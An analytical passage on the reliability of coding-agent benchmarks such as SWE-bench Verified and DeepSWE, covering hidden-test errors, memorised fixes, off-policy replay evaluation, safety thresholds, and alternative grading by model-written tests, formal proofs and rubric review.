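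The assumptions behind a pass also matter for a failure, though not always in the same way. A good contributor can fail for lack of information. A person who sent scikit-learn a patch to make the `copy` option work could have learned from reviewers that the project wanted a deprecation warning, and then written one, but the AI gets no such reply. If the merged fix was wrong, as in Flipt, a correct patch fails because the tests require the wrong behavior. And when several designs would have been acceptable, nobody knows whether the project would have taken another one. Django's developers chose to support addition for all lazy objects in django-13794, but they might have accepted a smaller repair to the filter if someone had submitted one.

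Knowledge of the later fix is the exception. It can help a system pass but gives no reason to discount a failure.

One also has to assume that the tests ran properly. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* names two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy, astropy-8872 and astropy-8707, that fail even with a correct patch because of faults in the test environment. Some tasks from Requests, a library for fetching web pages, sometimes fail because the tests contact outside websites that don't respond. A project would not have rejected a contribution because of a fault in the benchmark's container.

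### Judging a new policy from old decisions

Other fields have long faced the same problem. A hospital knows how patients responded to the treatments they received, but not how they would have responded to others. In off-policy evaluation, researchers use a log of decisions made under an old policy, or decision rule, to estimate how a new one would have performed.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed a solution for the front page of Yahoo. On each visit, the site highlighted one of about 20 news articles and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. If a new policy would have chosen a different article, the log doesn't contain the visitor's response. Their method, called replay, works as follows:

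1. For a share of visits, the site picks the article at random and logs the visitor's features, the article and whether there was a click.
2. The researchers go through the log and let the new policy choose an article for each visit.
3. If it chooses the article that the visitor saw, they keep the visit and count any click. A policy that learns may update itself from the result.
4. If it chooses another article, they ignore the visit completely.
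5. They divide the clicks by the number of visits they kept.

The estimated click rate is therefore

clicks on matching visits ÷ matching visits.

This is fair because the logged articles were chosen at random. With K articles to choose from, the log matches the new policy's choice with probability 1/K, whoever the visitor is, so the matching visits are a random sample of all visits. Li and colleagues proved that any sequence of events is as likely in the replay as it would be with live visitors, provided that each visit is an independent draw from an unchanging population. The method discards most of the data. With 20 articles, a log of 40 million visits leaves about two million. When Li and colleagues compared the estimates with live traffic over ten days, the two click rates were very close on each day.

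A replayed coding task also has one logged decision with a known outcome, the gold patch, which the project merged. The record shows an outcome for the AI's patch only if it is the same as the gold patch.

Unlike replay, a benchmark also grades patches that differ from the human fix, using the hidden tests to supply the outcome that was never observed. In this respect it is closer to a simulator that predicts how visitors would have responded. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid such simulators and warned that they almost always introduce bias.

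Strict replay could not work for code. Developers don't choose patches at random from a short list, and there are so many possible patches that few written by an AI would exactly match a logged one. Benchmark builders also keep only pull requests that projects merged, so every logged outcome is a success, and the formula would give 100% to any system that matched even once.

Researchers can run a new patch on the old program, but they can't go back and show a visitor from 2009 a different article to see whether they click. This makes it much easier to investigate whether a patch would have fixed the problem than whether the project would have merged it, since merging, like clicking, depends on a person's decision at a particular moment.

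Replay can also be inaccurate when conditions change over time. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that replay can be badly wrong for news, even though it is nearly unbiased in the standard theory. An article stays active for a few hours to two days and steadily loses clicks. Because replay discards most visits, a learning policy sees far fewer of them before the article disappears than it would on the live site.

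Coding benchmarks also leave out the effects of time, because each task starts from code that contains all the human developers' earlier work. An AI that contributed to a project for a year would have to build on its own earlier patches, including any that were hard to maintain, and separate tasks can't test how well it would do that.

Better statistics may not remove the need for live tests. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) compares several families of methods on stored code patches, and cautions that choosing among the methods for real use would still require a live randomised trial.

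### Why replayed tasks are still useful

Li and colleagues used logs because live tests are expensive, can annoy users and are hard to repeat when conditions change. Replayed tasks are useful for the same reasons, and they also come from real software problems.

Live data are also distorted, because people choose which jobs to give each agent and which results to submit. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates the probability that a project merges an agent's pull request at 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for Codex and 43% for Devin. These estimates allow for differences between repositories, but Devin's users may still have given it harder work. A benchmark removes any such difference by giving every agent the same tasks.

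METR recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence. It explicitly does not claim that they carry no signal or that people should stop using them to compare models. Its own research shows why other evidence is needed. In early 2025, when the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Anyone who had read the scores as the share of real work that AI could take over would have expected them to work faster.

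### Do the two kinds of error cancel?

Some errors in a resolve rate raise it and others lower it, so they partly cancel out. Two experiments changed the tests for 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests raised a system's score by up to 12 points, with a median gain of 9 points (45 tasks). The strengthened tests in Yu and colleagues' *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by 14.56 points on average. Subtracting the median gain from the average loss suggests that scores are about 5.6 points too high.

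This sum is unreliable, partly because the experiments did not cover the same 30 systems. Yu and colleagues collected their patches at the end of 2025, while Aggarwal and Hu's list includes a submission from February 2026. Also, neither figure is a count of confirmed errors, since some patches that passed the loosened tests are wrong and some that failed the strengthened ones may be right. Wu and colleagues likewise decline to combine error rates from different studies, because each rate depends on which patches were judged and how.

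The two changes also interact. Nobody ran the strengthened tests on the patches that only the loosened tests had accepted, and some of those patches would surely fail. If they failed as often as the patches that passed the original tests, about one in five, the median gain would shrink from 9 points to 7.2. On some tasks, the strengthened tests might again require arbitrary details that the loosened tests had dropped, because Yu and colleagues required every added test to pass with the gold patch.

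More cautious estimates lead to a different result. The control experiment suggested that about 45% of the regraded patches were correct, or 33 for each system, which would make each score 6.6 points too low. Wang and colleagues estimated that wrong patches had added about 6.4 points to the scores of three earlier systems, so the two errors would almost cancel. If the SWE-ABS figure is used instead of the 6.4 points, scores would be about 8 points too high.

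A score on Verified may be close to the share of problems that a system fixed, or several points above it, and the evidence doesn't show which. Even if wrong passes and wrong failures cancelled out exactly, those individual verdicts would still be wrong, and the score would not measure the share of fixes that maintainers would merge.

### Comparisons between systems

At Yahoo, replay compared policies more reliably than it estimated their click rates. The company sometimes forced an article into the main slot, which made live click rates differ from the replay estimates. But on any given day this affected different policies by about the same proportion, so the policy that did better in replay also did better on the live site. Li and colleagues could check this because they had live traffic for each policy.

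Errors in hidden tests affect systems' scores less evenly. Loosening the tests raised one system's score by 5.4 points more than another's, and strengthening them lowered one system's score by 6.6 points more than another's. A lead of two or three points between top systems is therefore very weak evidence that one is better. Loosening the tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 systems, by up to ten places. After Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 means an identical order.

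A lead of 20 or 30 points is much larger than any of these differences. It can still mislead if only one of the two systems had access to the later fix, although removing that access has so far lowered models' scores by at most 8 points.

### Trends over time

Constant errors in the tests make progress look slower than it is, for the same reason that they shrink the gap between two systems. A trend exaggerates progress when the errors change in the models' favour. Newer models may remember more fixes, search a project's history more often or guess developers' habits better. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The rise is still 38.5 points when measured from the 41.8% that GPT-5 reached under looser limits, far more than the three to seven points that models lost when researchers removed the later history. Memory could account for some of the rest, but it is hard to see how grading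 errors could account for most of it. Models clearly became much better at writing code that does what a detailed description asks for.

It is less clear how much this changed the work that projects accept. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers who moved to newer models with benchmark scores 5 to 18 points higher. The share of pull requests merged within seven days changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2). The share with failed automated checks did not change significantly either.

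This is good evidence that a rise in the score doesn't produce an equal rise in the merge rate. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because developers may give a better model harder jobs or open more pull requests with it. In both cases, they would get more done even if the merge rate stayed the same.

### Safety decisions that depend on a threshold

AI companies also use these scores to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI tracks coding ability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

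Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a checkpoint for autonomy. The checkpoint concerns models that can reliably complete most software tasks that would take one of the company's entry-level engineers two to eight hours. Anthropic tested for this with the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators had expected to take more than an hour. The threshold was an average above 22.5 tasks (50%) over ten trials, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 21.7.

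Aggarwal and Hu flagged 26 of apparently the same 45 tasks as overspecified, meaning that, according to two AI judges, their tests would reject some correct solutions. A model that solved all 19 of the other tasks and failed the flagged ones would score 42% and stay below the threshold. To cross it, a model has to pass more than 3.5 of the flagged tasks on average.

Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.8 tasks below the threshold. If the tests wrongly rejected one of its patches in each trial and wrongly accepted none, its true average was above it. The result probably made little practical difference, because this checkpoint belongs to AI Safety Level 3 and Anthropic already applied that level's safeguards.

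For a decision of this kind, false acceptances and remembered fixes may lead the company to take precautions too early, because they make a model look more capable than it is. False rejections make it look less capable, so the company may act too late. Because more than half of the tasks are in doubt, even a model that solves most of them correctly could score well below 22.5. A low score on these tasks is therefore a poor reason to leave out a safeguard, though a high score can still be a good reason to add one.

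## Ways of grading that depend less on the original fix

A hidden test that has been loosened or strengthened is still based on what one developer wrote for one fix. Other projects instead grade code using newly written tasks, tests written by models that were not shown the fix, mathematical specifications, or human judges.

### Tasks and tests written from scratch

Datacurve commissioned all 113 tasks in DeepSWE, its rival to SWE-Bench Pro, instead of collecting old pull requests. Shi (2026) said in *DeepSWE*, a talk on building the benchmark, that the task writers are vetted engineers who compete for bounties. Many maintain the projects they write tasks for or are core contributors to them. The tasks cover 91 repositories and five programming languages. Each has a reference solution, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has submitted these solutions to the projects. So at launch, a model could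 not have memorised a merged fix or found one in a project's history.

The tests are supposed to check only what a user of the code can observe. The written version of Shi's talk gives the example of `runHook`, a function that runs another function that a programmer passes to it. Suppose the request is for `runHook` to work with both functions that finish at once and functions that take time. One test passes it a quick function and another a slow one, and each checks that `runHook` ran the function and waited for it to finish. A solution has to use the name `runHook` because the request specifies it, but it can use private helpers with any names. In pylint-4551, by contrast, a solution without a helper called `get_annotation` fails every test.

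Datacurve's figures suggest that DeepSWE's tests err far less than Pro's, but they measure how often the tests disagreed with an AI judge, not how often they were wrong. An outside comparison also favors DeepSWE's tests. To choose tasks with reliable tests, *SWEPatchTest* had a language model look for weak checks and checks tied to one implementation. The model approved 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (97%) and 461 of Pro's 731 public tasks (63%). The 37% it rejected from Pro is close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers judged broken. Nobody has published a comparable human review of DeepSWE.

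In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) took a simpler approach and ran each reference solution through its own task's tests. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a program that the grading software needed. After Kim installed it, four solutions still failed, and they failed again when Kim reran them one at a time. Kim left open whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave random results, or the software they depend on had changed.

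The whole check cost less than a dollar. SWE-bench's builders had to run it on every task, because a fail-to-pass test must by definition pass with the gold patch. Builders who write new tests have to add the check deliberately. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), for example, admits a task only if the reference solution gets full marks and the starting code gets no more than 0.3 out of 1.

Datacurve does not appear to have answered Kim directly, but its *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a revision released about two weeks later. The company addressed two of the three causes Kim had considered by removing tests with random results from some tasks and fixing problems with changed dependencies. It also moved grading to a separate container and deleted later project history. Scores changed by less than four points for eight of ten model configurations, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

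In November, *Veritas* (2026) also found four reference solutions that did not get full marks in its own environment, possibly the same four, and three more whose results changed between runs. It then checked whether the tests for the remaining 106 tasks were too lenient by removing one block of changed lines at a time from each reference solution. On 36 tasks, at least one of these reduced patches still got full marks.

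*Veritas* counts every reduced patch as incomplete, but a removed block may contain only documentation or a change that the request did not call for. When it removed single lines instead, a patch still got full marks on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of those the patch had lost only a comment or some documentation. The 36 are therefore worth checking for lenient tests, but they are not confirmed faults. *Veritas* still calls DeepSWE's tests the strongest official ones it examined.

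DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch. No user had reported these problems and no project had decided how to solve them, so a score can't be compared with what a project actually did. Shi acknowledges that the benchmark has too little bug-finding and restructuring of existing code, and that some prompts still hint at a method. The benchmark is also small, which makes its scores less precise. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 70% and GPT-5.5 scored 67%, with margins of error of four and six points. Datacurve has published the tasks, so later models may be trained on them.

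Tests for new tasks aren't necessarily independent of the reference solution either. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), different people write the tests and the reference solution, in separate workspaces, from a shared description of the required behaviour. If one of them misreads the description, the reference solution will probably fail the tests, which exposes the mistake. For selected tasks, the builders also ran the tests on valid alternative solutions and on deliberately faulty ones, which the SWE-bench method doesn't require. This takes a lot of work, and the benchmark has 61 tasks.

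### Tests written by models

A language model can write tests without seeing the fix, and much more cheaply than a maintainer can. *TestJack* (2026) gives a model the task description, the code and the existing tests, and forbids it to search for the solution. A separate program then runs the model's new tests on a valid solution that the model never sees. If the tests fail, the model gets an edited failure report and repairs the tests.

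This makes it harder for the model to copy arbitrary details from the fix, but the fix can still influence the tests through the failure reports. If the fix departs from the issue and a test correctly follows the issue, the model will be told to change the test.

*SWEPatchTest* measured how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. Twelve combinations of model and coding tool wrote tests for 619 tasks from Pro, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench in several programming languages. The researchers ran the tests on the old code, the reference solution and 82,579 other patches, about 133 per task. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the tests made no mistakes, meaning they failed on the old code, passed with the reference solution, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one.

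| Model | Tests fail on old code and pass with reference | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistake on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught most incorrect patches but also rejected half of the correct ones. On the DeepSWE tasks, they rejected 97% of incorrect patches but accepted only 34% of correct ones, perhaps because longer tasks leave more choices open.

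These labels again come from the official tests. If the official tests misjudge even one of the 133 patches, a perfect set of generated tests will disagree with them, and the whole task will count as a failure. The 9.21% therefore understates how often the generated tests judged every patch correctly.

A task from the web server Caddy shows both kinds of disagreement. Caddy would not start if a user listed more than one address under the setting `default_bind`. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. The issue doesn't specify an order, so the official tests may be too strict. But GPT-5.6 Sol's test also required an error when the setting is empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests do, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

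Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. If all the "correct" patches that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected were actually wrong, about half of the patches that passed the official tests would be wrong, even though the researchers had selected tasks with good tests.

A model that writes both the patch and the tests may also make the same mistake in each. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 tasks, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed AI-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 33% of GPT-4o's. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, the shares rose to 25.5% and 36%. Generated tests are therefore less useful for grading if the system can see their results while it works.

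### Proofs instead of tests

A test tries a few inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. For SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues wrote a formal specification for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One concerns a fault in Matplotlib that cut off part of certain histograms, because the library calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification describes the correct edges x_min, x_max, y_min and y_max for any non-empty set of points V:

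- For every point (x, y) in V, x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max.
- Each of the four edges touches at least one point in V.

The first condition ensures that no point is cut off, and the second ensures that the frame is no larger than necessary. Any method of finding the edges is acceptable.

The AI must write a function in a language that a proof checker can check, such as Lean, and prove that it meets the specification for every possible V. It must also submit a Python patch that does the same thing. The function may call parts of Matplotlib that the fix doesn't change. Proving everything about those parts would take too long, so Ma and colleagues describe them with axioms, or assumed facts, which they test on many random inputs.

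They evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help:

| Help given | Patches that pass the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| The model writes its own specification and proof | 83.8–85.6% |
| The model learns which functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| The model receives the finished specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three proof systems. Writing its own specification didn't help the model. AI auditors passed only 56% of the specifications it wrote from the issue alone, and most of the rest failed because they covered only part of what the issue required. A patch can be proved correct against an incomplete specification and still be wrong.

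Someone also has to decide whether the official specifications are right. An AI agent wrote them with access to the issue, the gold patch and the hidden tests. Automatic checks confirmed that the repaired code satisfies each specification and that the old code does not. Other AI agents then looked for correct code that a specification would exclude and wrong code that it would allow. The researchers inspected only some of the 500 results by hand. They acknowledge that no proof can show that a formal specification matches what someone meant by an informal request.

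The specifications also depend on the original fix, because the agent adjusted each one by checking whether code could satisfy it and still fail a fail-to-pass test. Ma and colleagues' central claim is that any patch equivalent to verified code will pass the hidden tests. For that to hold in django-16667, the specification must require the text "0-0-0" for an oversized year, although the issue doesn't mention it. Proofs of this kind can prevent many false acceptances, but they still reject correct patches that the hidden tests wrongly reject.

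This also makes the gain of about ten points from supplying the specification harder to interpret, because some of it may come from telling the model what the tests expect, as the requirement lists in SWE-Bench Pro do. Ma and colleagues screened the specifications for anything that would reveal more about the fix than the issue does, but a few still reveal somewhat more.

Some changes can't be specified this way. Of 266 Python tasks from Pro, 22 failed under every proof system, mostly because the gold patch only renamed or moved code. A proof of behaviour also doesn't show whether the code is readable.

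### People judging against a rubric

GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work such as reports and presentations. Because no test could grade this work, experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. Reviewers can also judge patches, using a rubric (a written list of criteria). A criterion such as "the error message tells the user which file is missing" allows any suitable wording, whereas an automated test may accept only one.

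OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench took an estimated 27 minutes and $33 per label. If judging a patch took as much time and money, having three reviewers judge each of a system's 500 patches on Verified would take about 670 hours of reviewers' time and cost about $50,000. Each new system would need the same review, while hidden tests can grade it in hours at little expense.

The reviewers would also disagree with each other, as OpenAI's annotators often did despite detailed instructions. A rubric can specify which qualities count, but reviewers still have to judge whether a patch has them.

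An AI judge is cheaper but can misapply even an explicit rubric. *Veritas* examined the judge used in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents answer questions using software tools. The judge compares each answer with a list of facts. When *Veritas* submitted the list itself as the answer, the judge gave full marks on only 475 of 500 tasks. It rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but on 100 tasks it failed answers that were off by 4%.

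### Saying more about each verdict

Benchmarks that keep their historical tests can at least report what a pass is based on. Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of evidence. The right-hand column below shows their scheme applied to SWE-bench Verified.

| Dimension | What to record | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and what the system could see | Developers wrote them with the fix; they are hidden during the task but public online |
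| Behavioural scope | Which behaviour the tests cover | Only the test files that the original pull request changed |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from | Usually the developer who wrote the gold patch |
| Execution integrity | Whether the tests ran and the program read the results properly | Fixing the log reader changed the test lists for 271 tasks |
| Label adjudication | Who checked the verdict against the requirements | Nobody, for an individual patch |

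Wu and colleagues don't combine the five dimensions into a score, because strong evidence in one may not make up for a weakness in another. They also ask evaluators to report how many cases remain uncertain and how much the checking cost. They have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the profile the same way, or whether it would improve decisions.

Ganhotra argues that whoever publishes a leaderboard should be responsible for providing an audit trail with it. The trail should include the hidden requirements and a second score on any cleaner subset, and describe how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, what they did to limit leaks of the answers, and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its audits without the label for each task, which prevents others from recalculating scores.

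The same rule would apply to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone checked it.

An audit trail doesn't correct any verdicts. Once its list of hidden requirements is published online, future models can be trained on it, and a pass on those tasks will be weaker evidence of coding ability. Benchmark builders could reduce this problem by releasing the details only when they retire a task.

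An invented task shows what a fuller report might look like. A user writes that a program can't save a report if its title contains slashes, as in a date. File names can't contain slashes, so the gold patch replaces each one with a hyphen. The hidden test saves a report called "Sales 3/4" and requires the file to be named "Sales 3-4". Two systems attempt the task 20 times each, and reviewers who have not seen the gold patch judge every patch against the issue.

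| What the patch does | Hidden test | Reviewers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces every slash with a hyphen | pass | correct | 8 | 7 |
| Replaces only the first slash, so full dates still fail | pass | wrong | 6 | 1 |
| Replaces every slash with an underscore | fail | correct | 2 | 7 |
| Deletes the slashes, giving "Sales 34" | fail | undecided | 2 | 4 |
| Still can't save the report | fail | wrong | 2 | 1 |

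The reviewers can't settle the fourth kind of patch because the report now saves, but under a name that could mislead, and the issue doesn't say how closely the name must match the title. The published result would be:

| | Attempts | Passes | Judged correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| System B | 20 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

System A passes the tests on 70% of its patches, and System B on 40%. But the reviewers judged 50% to 60% of System A's patches correct, depending on how the undecided ones turn out, compared with 70% to 90% of System B's. System B is therefore better on this task whatever the outcome of the undecided cases. If the ranges had overlapped, readers could have seen from the report that there wasn't enough evidence to tell which system was better.

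Having people judge every patch would be impractical for most benchmarks, but they could judge a random sample of both passing and failing patches. Sampling only the passing patches would miss System B's seven underscore patches, which are half of its correct ones.
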